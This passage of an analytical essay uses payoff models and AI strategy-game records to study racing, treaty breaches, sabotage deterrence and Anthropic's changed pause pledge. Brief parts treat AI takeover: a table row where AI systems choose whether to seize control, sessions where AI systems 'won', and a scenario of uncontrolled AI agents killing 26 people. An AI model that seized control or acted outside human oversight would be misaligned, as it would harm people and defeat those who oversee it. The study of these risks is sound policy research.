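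In quite a few games, the facilitators also saw what they call "bad losers". A bloc that was behind, such as China with Tencent or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft, attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Broken promises and these attacks are both responses to what happened earlier in the game, so the baseline race, in which two labs choose once between Safe and Fast, cannot represent either.

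### The defection check

Some of the evidence on broken agreements comes from an optional rule called the defection check. After the teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicates how easy defection would be, based on how much effort the parties put into verification.

The check reveals breaches that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it also presents every team with the idea of cheating. The question alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because players didn't accept every option the facilitator offered. No team chose to delay deployment.

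The count is harder to interpret, because the chance of at least one defection depends on how many parties the facilitator asks and how often. If four parties each defect independently with probability 0.16, at least one defects in half of all games, although 84% of the answers are honest promises to comply. If the facilitator repeats the question in three turns, a probability of 0.06 is enough. With only two parties and a single question, a probability of 0.16 produces a defection in 29% of games. Treaties can therefore break in most games even when teams usually comply, so a modeller who wants to study a treaty between two labs needs each party's defection rate.

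Coders should therefore record each answer separately, along with the ease of defection that the facilitator announced. Comparing treaties that were easy and hard to break would show how much verification changes behaviour. Coders should also use a separate label for breaches that a team planned without being asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give separate figures for games with and without the check, and the 43 games had so few treaties that any rate would be rough.

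### Stages, a promise and a clock

In the baseline race, a lab that goes Fast breaks no promise, because it never made one. To represent a sudden breach, a model needs stages, so that a lab can be Safe in one and Fast in the next. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. A model of a sudden breach also needs labs to promise beforehand to be Safe, because otherwise going Fast is an ordinary choice. Finally, it needs a rule for how likely the race is to continue, because a breach is sudden only if others have little time left to respond.

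In the simplest version, the labs earn the baseline payoffs in each stage. Both promise to stay Safe. After each stage, the race continues with probability δ and otherwise ends. If either lab goes Fast, the other sees it at the end of the stage, and both go Fast in every later stage. This punishment is credible because Fast is the better reply to Fast.

A lab that keeps the deal earns 50 per stage. A lab that breaks it earns 60 once and then 37.5 per stage. A breach therefore gains 10 now and loses 12.5 in every later stage. The expected number of later stages is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal pays if

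12.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10,

which means δ ≥ 10/22.5, or about 0.44.

So two labs can keep their promises without a court to enforce them if the chance of another stage is at least 44%. They may still race, because racing in every stage is also an equilibrium at any δ.

This calculation assumes the race continues after a disaster. If a disaster instead ends the race for good, a lab that cheats has a one-in-five chance of losing all its future earnings in the stage when it cheats, and a one-in-four chance in each stage of racing that follows. The threshold then falls to about 0.30.

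The threshold also differs between strong and weak labs. In the earlier example in which lab A poached some of B's researchers, A gets 60 from mutual Safe, 63.75 from cheating and 45 from racing, so it keeps the deal if δ is at least 0.2. Lab B gets 40, 52.5 and 30, so it keeps the deal only if δ is at least 0.56. The weaker lab should therefore be the first to break the deal, whereas in Intelligence Rising the defector usually had a lot of research capacity. Both can be true if the defectors had plenty of resources but were still behind a rival, or if the poorer teams were too weak to win even by cheating. Coders could check which explanation holds by recording the defector's place in the race.

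### Why breaches gather near the end

In the model so far, all stages are alike, so a deal worth keeping in the first stage is worth keeping in every stage. In a strategy game, the chance of another stage falls as a player gets close to finishing.

Suppose the race has an ordinary phase followed by a single closing stage that begins without warning. For example, a stolen breakthrough might suddenly put several teams within reach of the top of the technology tree. Because no stage follows the closing one, both labs go Fast in it regardless of what they did before. During the ordinary phase, a lab that breaches the deal still gains 10 and loses 12.5 for each ordinary stage to come. The deal therefore holds during that phase if the next stage has at least a 0.44 chance of being ordinary. In that case, both labs keep the deal until the closing stage and then break it at the same time.

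This works only because the labs don't know from the start which stage will be the last. If both did, the deal would unravel back to the beginning, as in the timed race of the previous section, and no agreement would last long enough to break late. Players of Intelligence Rising know roughly when the session will end, and some of them made agreements anyway. They may not have reasoned that far back, or they may have hoped that their rivals hadn't.

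Defections may also cluster late because teams sign some agreements late. An agreement signed in the last two turns can only break then. Coders should record when each agreement began and how many turns it lasted, since the turn in which it ended is not very informative by itself.

### Breaches, withdrawals and changes of government

A coder could label several different events "defection". The table shows how each one affects the two labs' promise, using the same stage payoffs.

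| How the deal ends | What the lab that leaves earns | Chance of another stage needed to keep the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach that the rival sees after one stage | 60, then 37.5 per stage | 0.44 |
| Secret breach that the rival misses for one more stage | 60 twice, then 37.5 per stage | 0.67 |
| Withdrawal announced before the stage begins | 37.5 per stage | Any, since leaving never pays |
| New government drops the deal, with a one-in-four chance before each stage | 37.5 per stage after the change | 0.59 |

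Secrecy helps a lab that cheats by delaying its rival's response, as the lag does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a lab instead announces that it is leaving the deal, its rival can speed up at the same moment, so the lab gets 37.5 rather than the 50 it could have had. With these payoffs, no lab would openly leave a deal that everyone else was keeping. If a team does this in a game, the coder should look for something that changed beforehand.

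A racing outsider would be one such change. In the three-lab race from the section on coalitions, if labs A and B are Safe while C is Fast, A and B each get 16.7. If A announces that it is leaving and B immediately does the same, each gets 25, so A gains by leaving even though it gives notice.

A new president can drop a treaty even though the predecessor who signed it kept the promise. In Intelligence Rising, players often departed from the previous US strategy in the turn after a transfer of power, and this could be worse late in the game if AI had become a major political issue. In the model, a possible change of government weakens the deal long before any election, because both sides have less future cooperation to lose. If a new government drops the deal with probability x before each stage, the chance of another stage has to be at least 0.44/(1 − x) for the deal to hold, which is 0.89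 when x is one half.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 shows why coders should read the terms of a promise before they label its end. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits the pledge. The company argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

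The change was public but came without advance notice. In the 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company promised to update the public text before any changes took effect. The 2026 version lets it publish changes on the day they take effect, as it did with this one. The lack of notice gave Anthropic little advantage over rivals, though, because by its own account it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and going ahead.

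Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on whether its earlier commitments were conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in the earlier versions. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, and they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that the text was clearly written as unconditional and that Anthropic employees had never described it otherwise. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling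 Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Coding the event only as "Anthropic drops its pause pledge" would leave out this disagreement.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still had an appendix with some promises to delay. Anthropic says it will hold back development and deployment if it is clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and it can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it also promises to match their safeguards and to delay until it can. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold.

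According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker ones, which the company will strengthen if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The old policy resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' race that starts Safe and then copies the rival, while the new one resembles the strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han added, which starts Unsafe and then copies. Two labs that start Safe and copy each other stay Safe, but two that start Unsafe race forever, even though each would slow down if the other did. The comparison is a little harsh on Anthropic, which kept all its existing safeguards.

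In the baseline race, the chance of disaster is 20% if lab A stays Safe while B races, and 25% if both race. For A's withdrawal to raise the risk, as Anthropic argues, being at the front would have to let A reduce the danger of every Fast system, including B's, from 0.25 to below 0.2. Anthropic does claim something like this when it says that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. A race model that includes this claim needs to link one lab's position to the safety of the other labs' systems.

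### Attacks on the leader in the games

In the facilitators' example of a "bad loser", China and Tencent learn from public research or spying that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work or position themselves to steal it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a runner-up will probably feel justified in attacking when a rival is about to deploy, because the runner-up fears for its own survival.

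The facilitators frequently saw a leader's strong safety work wasted because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop the leader from locking in its own values. In other games the leader's carelessness provoked the attack, most often by China when two American firms were racing each other and neglecting safety.

Some attacks targeted the leader's supplies. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its military seized the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. This set American companies back but didn't stop AI research. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved the endgame. It destroyed data centres, caused the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly.

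### A threat that deters but doesn't pay

This example returns to a single stage, in which lab A has gone Fast and lab B is Safe, so A expects 60 and B expects 20. B can now also attack, which lowers its own payoff by 10 whether or not the attack succeeds. Before that deduction, the attack has probability a of erasing A's advantage and leaving each lab with 37.5, as if both had raced. If it fails, the payoffs stay at 60 and 20 before the deduction.

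If A is sure that B will attack, it expects 60 − 22.5a from going Fast. This is less than the 50 it gets from mutual Safe if

a > 10/22.5, or about 0.44.

This equals the continuation threshold because in both cases A weighs a gain of 10 against a chance of falling from 60 to 37.5.

B makes its decision after A has gone Fast. Accepting the situation gives B 20, and attacking gives it 20 + 17.5a − 10. Attacking is better if

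a > 10/17.5, or about 0.57.

Between these figures, B's threat to attack would deter A if A believed it, but A has no reason to. At a = 0.5, A would get only 48.75 from going Fast if B were certain to attack, so it would rather stay Safe. But once A has gone Fast, B gets 18.75 from attacking and 20 from doing nothing. A can work this out, so it goes Fast and B does nothing. Above a = 0.57, B would attack and A knows it, so A stays Safe. A model that shows only successful deterrence would therefore contain no attacks, and neither would the record of a game in which the threat worked.

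If an attack costs less than about 7.8, B is willing to carry out any threat strong enough to deter A. Theft can have the same effect. If a successful attack lets B take A's place, so that B gets 60 and A gets 20, both thresholds fall to 0.25. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent wanted to halt the research or steal it, and a coder should note which of these an attack achieved.

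Fear of losing the race changes the figures more than cost does. R, introduced in the section on nationalization, is the amount a government loses if its rival finishes first with a working system. The table gives the two thresholds when both labs are run by governments with the same R.

| Each government's R | B carries out the attack if a is above | A is deterred if a is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
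| 50 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.25 | Never deterred |

Fear makes B more eager to pull A back and A more eager to get ahead. At R = 50 and a = 0.5, B attacks and A goes Fast anyway. This looks much more like Intelligence Rising than the case without fear does, since teams in that game kept racing even though runners-up often attacked.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to rely on this kind of threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals could start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more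 often. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default situation, which states only have to recognise. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one, they say, would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. In the attack model's terms, they claim that a is high and the cost of attacking is low. If so, B's threat is credible and A stays Safe.

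Their preference for covert sabotage doesn't fit this argument well. They point out that training runs are often unpredictable even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. But a leader that blames a failed run on a bug learns nothing about the risk of attack, so covert sabotage can slow a rival without deterring it.

Whether the threat of attack deters A also depends on what happens after the attack. The attack option above leaves A in an even race, which is worse for A than mutual Safe. Suppose instead that sabotage just stops A's project and both labs go back to being Safe. B would then attack if a is above 0.33, because 30a would exceed the 10 it loses by attacking. But A gets 60 if the attack fails and 50 if it succeeds, so it loses nothing by racing. To deter A, sabotage has to leave it worse off than if it had never raced, for example by destroying chips it already had.

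The attack's purpose also matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) both cover the fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage and the fear that it will build an AI it can't control. An attack that only levels the race can relieve the first fear, but it increases the second danger because two racing labs are more likely to cause a disaster than one.

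### Objections to sabotage deterrence

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes the claim that a is high. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that it is hard to imagine either side having good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

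In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the think tank IAPS expects China to watch American AI development closely and thinks American projects probably can't stop it from following their technical progress. IAPS also notes that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore know what American projects are doing and still not regard it as a threat.

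Deterrence also weakens if B sometimes attacks A by mistake when A is Safe. Suppose an attack always works and leaves both labs with 37.5, whether the target is Fast or Safe. If B attacks 60% of the time when A is Fast, A expects 46.5 from going Fast. If B also attacks by mistake 20% of the time when A is Safe, A expects 47.5 from staying Safe, so the threat still deters A. If B makes that mistake 30% of the time, A expects only 46.25 from staying Safe and does better by going Fast.

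B may also want to attack a leader it knows is careful. Thomas Schelling argued that deterrence needs a credible threat against an adversary that defects and credible restraint toward one that cooperates, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this to AI. Suppose A is so far ahead that it wins 90% of the time even when both labs are Safe. B's expected payoff is 10, and an attack that levels the race would raise it to 50. B gains from attacking once a is above 0.25, although A has done nothing wrong. If A expects an attack whether or not it is Safe, the threat gives it no reason to be Safe. In Intelligence Rising, leaders that invested in safety and were still attacked faced this problem.

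*Demonstrating Restraint* also discusses a speculative way around the credibility gap, in which a state builds its own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure to degrade automatically on credible evidence that it has broken its commitments. In the attack model, nobody would then have to decide whether to punish a breach, so the threshold of 0.57 would no longer apply. If the degradation harmed A as much as an attack, it would only have to happen in 44% of breaches. The United States could train new systems without the mechanism. Under the proposal, detecting such systems would itself trigger the degradation, so the mechanism still depends on detection.

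*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides down, but cautions that it may not last. Better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. In the attack model, these changes would lower *a* for low-cost attacks, and the attacks that still worked would cost far more than 10.

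Tan questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as it could still retaliate, so the more damage D a war would do, the more a successful first strike must be worth to justify the risk. With the earlier cost of 10 and D of 100, and a 0.75 probability that the first strike succeeds, the state strikes only if success is worth more than 46.7. Doubling D raises this threshold to 80. In Tan's AI race, the threshold for preemption stays at 13.3, because waiting doesn't protect a player from its rival's system.

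Adding sabotage to Tan's payoffs as the missing form of retaliation gives a mixed result. Suppose the side that does not deploy first stops the other's system with probability a, at no loss to itself, and the deployer still loses its 10. The preemption threshold becomes 13.3/(1 − a). At a = 0.5, it doubles to 26.7, so players wait for a more valuable system before they rush. But the value at which deployment is worthwhile for the leader also rises, from 46.7 to 60. Players still deploy at an expected loss over a range 33.3 wide, and D still has no effect on where that range begins. In this version, unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed, it postpones the rush to deploy without making anyone weigh the catastrophe.

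### Harm to everyone else

So far, the attack option includes only what the two labs gain and lose. But people on neither side can lose their electricity, their jobs or their lives, and a war could spread. In one session of the AI Futures exercise, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan immediately became more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. One attack had given the players a reason to fight over another target.

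A modeller can add a payoff term K for the harm to others that the attacker takes into account. Attacking is then worthwhile only if 17.5a is greater than 10 + K. With K = 5, a has to be above 0.86, and once K reaches 7.5, no attack is worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. Caring about bystanders therefore makes a government's threat less believable. Several of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, such as putting data centres far from cities and preferring cyberattacks to missiles, would make an attack less harmful, which would lower K and make the threat easier to believe.

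K includes only the harm the attacker takes into account, which may be a small part of the full harm. The model needs K to predict whether an attack happens and the full harm to measure how bad it is. A game record can supply evidence about K if the players argued about casualties before they attacked. The facilitator determines the full harm by deciding what the attack does to the rest of the world.

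## Deciding which moves belong in the model

Players of strategy games form blocs, pay rivals, take over labs, hide projects, break treaties and attack the leader. A modeller can add any one of these moves to the baseline race with one or two extra numbers, but adding all of them would produce a model with a dozen or more numbers that nobody has measured. Four questions help to decide which moves to keep:

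1. Does the move recur across games?
2. Does it survive a change of rules and of facilitator?
3. Does adding it change the equilibrium or the ranking of policies?
4. Can anyone give the new term a range of values?

The order makes sense because a move doesn't need a payoff term if one confused player made it or a rule pushed everybody into it. But a modeller who would have to pay for new games to test the rules can calculate the consequences first.

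### Recurrence

One game is enough to show that a move is possible. In the published session of Intelligence Rising, though, Alphabet's player broke a treaty openly because the player didn't understand how secret actions worked. If open breaches happened in several other games, misunderstanding the rules would be a less likely explanation.

A move that is missing from the records may still occur in several percent of games. If players bribed a regulator in 3% of all games, the records of 43 independent games would contain no such bribe with probability 0.97^43, or 27%. That probability falls to 5% when the true rate is 6.7%. Using 5% as the cutoff, a move that nobody saw in 43 games could therefore still occur in up to about 7% of games. Facilitators filled in forms for only 17 of the Intelligence Rising games, and a move missing from all 17 forms could, by the same cutoff, occur in up to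 about 16% of games.

The moves that coders have rarely seen help them estimate how many they have missed. Suppose the codebook has four moves that appear in exactly one game and two that appear in exactly two. If a rare move turns up once on average in a set of games this size, it is as likely to appear in no game as in exactly one, and half as likely to appear in two. Four moves seen once and two seen twice fit this pattern, so there are probably about four that nobody has seen. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to find, gives the general rule:

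unseen moves ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where f₁ is the number of moves seen in one game and f₂ the number seen in two. Here it gives 16/4 = 4. The true number is usually higher, because some moves are much rarer than others.

The estimate depends heavily on the codebook. If the coders merge two of the moves seen once into a single label, f₁ falls to 2, f₂ rises to 3, and the estimate drops below 1. If they split one of the moves seen twice into two labels, f₁ rises to 6, f₂ falls to 1, and the estimate rises to 18. Coders should therefore settle the codebook before calculating the estimate. The number of new moves to expect in the next game is a steadier figure, and is roughly f₁ divided by the number of games. With four moves seen once in 43 games, this is 0.09, or one new move in about eleven games.

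All these figures assume independent games. In an appendix, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list who ran each of the 43 games. Ten had more than one facilitator, and one person ran each of the other 33: Avin ran 12, Gruetzemacher 11 and James Fox 10. If a facilitator's habits decided everything that happened, the 43 games would carry as much information as three. The truth lies somewhere in between and depends on ρ, the correlation between two games with the same facilitator. If each facilitator ran a third of the games, the effective number of games would be

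43 / (1 + 13.3 × ρ).

With ρ at 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 18 independent games, and the upper limit on the frequency of an unseen move rises from 7% to 15%. With ρ at 0.3, it is equivalent to about 9 games and the limit is 29%. Nobody has measured ρ. Shared players reduce the information further. For example, all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where many people already work on AI risk.

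A modeller can also use the appendix to check whether facilitators influenced which moves appeared. Suppose a move appears in three of the 33 games that each had only one facilitator. If facilitators made no difference, the same person would have run all three 9% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of influence. For a move that appears in six of these games, the figure is about 0.1%, so if one person ran all six, a modeller should suspect that the facilitator influenced whether the move appeared.

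### Rules and facilitators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a related rule or game asset beside most of the patterns they saw. These are possible causes to check, but the list doesn't show that they produced the patterns. The table gives seven patterns, each with a change to the game that would help separate the players' choices from the effects of the design.

| Pattern | Related rule | Change that would test it |
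|---|---|---|
| Several teams finish on the final turn | Victory conditions, and a separate safety roll for each team | End the game at a random turn |
| Teams break treaties in secret and denounce others in public | Secret actions | Give every secret action a chance of exposure |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions, and scores for soft, hard and cyber power | Give the runner-up a good result it can reach without attacking |
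| The US rarely nationalizes a company | Extra checks for the US team | Use the same checks for China |
| Governments react too late | Problems built into the technology tree | Warn governments a turn earlier |
| US policy swings after elections | A die roll every two turns | Play some games without elections |
| Global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | A stability score | Let players describe stability in words |

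Some of these patterns come largely from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The part that came from the players is that governments seldom acted early, although they could have. Elections are similar. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher says that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, but the rules make a change of power possible every second turn.

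The extra checks on American takeovers could produce a large contrast by themselves. Suppose both governments try to take over a company in half of all games. China always succeeds, while the United States has to pass two checks, with a 60% chance of passing each. China would then take over a company in 50% of games and the United States in 18%, although both tried equally often. A modeller can still include American resistance, because companies can go to court and Congress can object. But the evidence for this comes from American law and politics, and the games add only that their designers agree.

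The facilitator's rulings are another possible source of artefacts. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much such rulings can vary, using 378 moves from nine scripted games about the aftermath of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Each move came with claimed odds of success, which the referee turned into a target number for a twenty-sided die roll. Epstein kept every roll fixed and changed only how the referee set the target. When the same language model ruled on the same moves twice, 14 to 16% of outcomes changed if it set the target freely, and 3 to 6% if it started from the rulebook's number.

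The facilitators of Intelligence Rising resolve policy actions mostly by free judgement. Four teams taking two actions per turn take 40 to 56 actions in a game of five to seven turns. If human facilitators were as inconsistent as Epstein's referees, a facilitator who ruled on the same actions again would change six to nine outcomes per game. It is unknown whether they are, because Epstein's referees were language models and the players followed a script. Epstein's paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein is affiliated with the organisation that publishes the exercise.

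Counts can hide such changes. In the same test, a panel of four language models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Two facilitators could therefore produce the same rate of successful cyberattacks with different attacks succeeding, and the rest of each game would develop differently. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every re-run.

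Epstein cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist who argues that the referee is the dominant player and that analysts should study referees' behaviour as they study the players'. Analysts can do this by giving a second facilitator the written orders for one turn and the history up to that point, then comparing the two sets of rulings. The comparison identifies the rulings on which the facilitators disagree, though it can't show what the players would have done next. Epstein also proposes that designers show, before any run, that players could take more than one path. If a runner-up can get a good result only by attacking, analysts can learn little about runners-up from an attack.

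### Other games, other answers

A move that appears in games by different designers is less likely to be an artefact of one game's design. The early free-form sessions of Intelligence Rising had almost no rules, yet players still spied, poached researchers and formed lasting coalitions. In the AI Futures exercises, which a different team runs, players bargained over a pause and fired missiles at data centres. Bargaining and attacks on a rival therefore appeared under different rules and facilitators, although the two games probably draw on overlapping groups of people.

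Outcomes vary more between sessions than moves do. In the two AI Futures sessions described in the section on coalitions, humans won when the US government was the one that feared an AI takeover, and the AI systems won when it was China. Both sessions included a government that wanted a pause and a rival that could refuse one, so the same structure fits both. The sessions differed in which government was worried and which was ahead, and a modeller can represent those differences with numbers. The comparison is imperfect because the AI systems' goals may also have differed. The player who controls those systems draws their goals from a set that includes harmful and harmless ones.

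A better comparison would change one thing at a time. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a team that adapted the tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, running it once as designed and then once with a new scenario about animal welfare. The first run shows how new facilitators affect the original game, and the second adds the effect of the new scenario. With only one run of each, chance could still explain any difference.

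Exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, show how the choice of which roles to give players can decide what the record of a game contains. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Eleven to 14 participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The participants first heard of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. Nobody played China, the AI agents or a company.

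*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario with a similar design, Two Moonshots. Participants received an intelligence report that China planned to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. The Chinese government could not change this plan in response to anything the participants recommended.

These records can't show whether a rival would retaliate, join a treaty or break one, and more runs wouldn't help. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations. If 300 of them contained no attack by a rival, the limit from the earlier calculation would be 1%, but only if a rival could have attacked. The records are more useful for deciding what each player in the model knows. In Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait if China had launched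 the attack, and to work closely with China if a rogue AI had. They thought they couldn't do both, so a model of this crisis needs to include who knows the culprit's identity and when they learn it.

### Consequences

The next table lists the variants of the baseline race from the earlier sections. It shows when each addition changes the labs' behaviour or the danger, and how. In the baseline, both labs go Fast and the chance of disaster is 25%.

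| Addition | No change if | Change if | Choices after the change | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger lab A | A wins 60% of races at equal speed | A is 12 times as fast as B | A Safe, B Fast | 6.25% |
| A bloc in a three-lab race | Two labs join | All three join | All Safe | 0 |
| The winner shares the prize | The share is below 25% | The share is 25 to 44% | Both Safe or both Fast | 0 or 25% |
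| Governments that count harm to others (H = 100) | They run one lab | They run both labs | Both Safe or both Fast | 0 or 25% |
| Those two governments also fear each other | R is at most 33 | R is above 33 | Both Fast | 25% |
| Labs can see each other's speed | Cheating stays hidden for over 56% of the race | It comes out sooner | Both Safe or both Fast | 0 or 25% |
| The race has further stages | The chance of another stage is below 44% | The chance is at least 44% | Both Safe or both Fast | 0 or 25% |
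| A Safe lab can attack a Fast one | Attacks succeed less than 57% of the time | They succeed more often | Both Safe or both Fast | 0 or 25% |
| AI systems choose whether to seize control | They have an even chance of success | Their chance is below 40% | Both Fast | 0 |
| The winner can delay deployment | The rival's chance of overtaking is above 25% | The chance is below 25% | Both Fast, and the winner waits | Under 6.25% |

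Every addition matters at some values and not at others, so a modeller can't accept or reject a move without some idea of its size. Half of the additions only make a second equilibrium possible. Both labs going Fast is still an equilibrium, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Coded negotiations may help more than counts of moves, because they record what players told each other to expect.

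An addition can also leave the equilibrium unchanged and still change which policy is best. Suppose governments run both labs, ignore harm to outsiders and lose R = 100 if the rival succeeds. Both go Fast and the chance of disaster is 25%, as in the baseline race. A modeller who looked only at the equilibrium would therefore leave out the fear of a rival's success.

The section on secrecy discussed two kinds of safety research. One halves the probability that a Fast system causes a disaster, to 12.5%. The other speeds up careful work, so that a Safe lab beats a Fast one 40% of the time instead of 20%. In the baseline race, the second is better because it leads both labs to choose Safe. With the first, both labs still choose Fast, and the chance of disaster is 12.5%.

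The ranking of the two programmes reverses when governments are fearful. Under the programme for quicker careful work, a government gets 50 − 50 = 0 if both are Safe and 45 − 40 = 5 if it goes Fast against a Safe rival. Against a Fast rival, it gets 40 − 45 = −5 from Safe and 0 from Fast. Both governments therefore go Fast, and the chance of disaster stays at 25%, twice what it would be under the programme for less dangerous systems. A modeller advising on research funding should include fear in the model.

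### Ranges of values

Since every move has a threshold, a range of estimates is often enough to decide whether to include it. In the baseline race, attacks deter a Fast rival only if they succeed at least 57% of the time. If experts agreed that attacks succeed 20 to 50% of the time, the modeller could leave the option out and record why. But as the previous section described, some experts think that nobody can defend a data centre, while others doubt that either side could hit enough of them. A range that covers both views includes 57%, so the option has to stay.

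Games can supply ranges directly. Epstein describes a method that the wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends for analytical games. Each participant writes down the odds that a move will succeed, and everyone reveals their number at once. The group uses the median and records the spread. But a narrow spread may only mean that the participants have read the same things. In Epstein's test, the spread among the four language models did not show which rulings were fragile.

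Other records give a ranking but no numbers. In Two Moonshots, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American AI or countering China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. In the baseline race's terms, the first group had a high R relative to H. The disagreement also shows that R and H can vary a lot within one government. The gamble described in the section on nationalization would turn such views into a number for enmity.

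For some terms, nobody can offer a credible range. The 40% threshold for AI systems in the table above comes from an invented value for cooperating, and no game can confirm that value because a human plays the AI. The modeller can still report how the threshold depends on the value, which helps someone designing the monitoring but doesn't predict how often disasters will happen.

### One large model or several small ones

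Each of the ten additions in the table can be included or left out, which gives 1,024 possible models. A single model with all ten, each taking one of three values, would have 59,049 settings. Its builder could search these by computer but would struggle to explain why a policy worked in one setting and failed in another. Small models are easier to check, and readers can see which assumption drives each result.

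However, small models miss interactions between moves. In the attack example, a success rate of 60% is enough to deter a rival. If both governments also have R = 50, deterrence needs a success rate of 80%, so at 60% the runner-up still attacks but the leader races anyway. Separate models of attacks and of fear would each miss this. A reasonable rule is to put two moves in the same model when one changes the other's threshold, and otherwise to model them separately.

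With a set of small models, the modeller can look for a policy that does tolerably in all of them. The table gives the chance of disaster under four policies in four versions of the race. The winner keeps its promise in every version except the second, where the labs expect it to pay half the time.

| Policy | Baseline race | Winner may not pay | Governments with H = 100 | Governments with R = 100 |
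|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 0 or 25% | 25% |
| Winner shares half the prize | 0 | 0 or 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Fast systems half as dangerous | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Careful work quicker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Quicker careful work is at least as good as every other policy in the first three versions, and no better than doing nothing in the fourth. Making Fast systems less dangerous is never ideal, but it is the only policy that keeps the chance of disaster below 25% in every version. Someone who wants to limit the worst case would choose to make Fast systems less dangerous. Someone willing to put a probability on each version would choose quicker careful work if they thought the version with fearful governments was less than 50% likely. The two would therefore disagree about how frightened governments are, and could look for evidence on that.

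Making Fast systems safer can also increase the risk of disaster, an effect that doesn't show up in the worst case. When governments are careful, Fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so a race that might have had no disasters now always carries a 12.5% risk of one.

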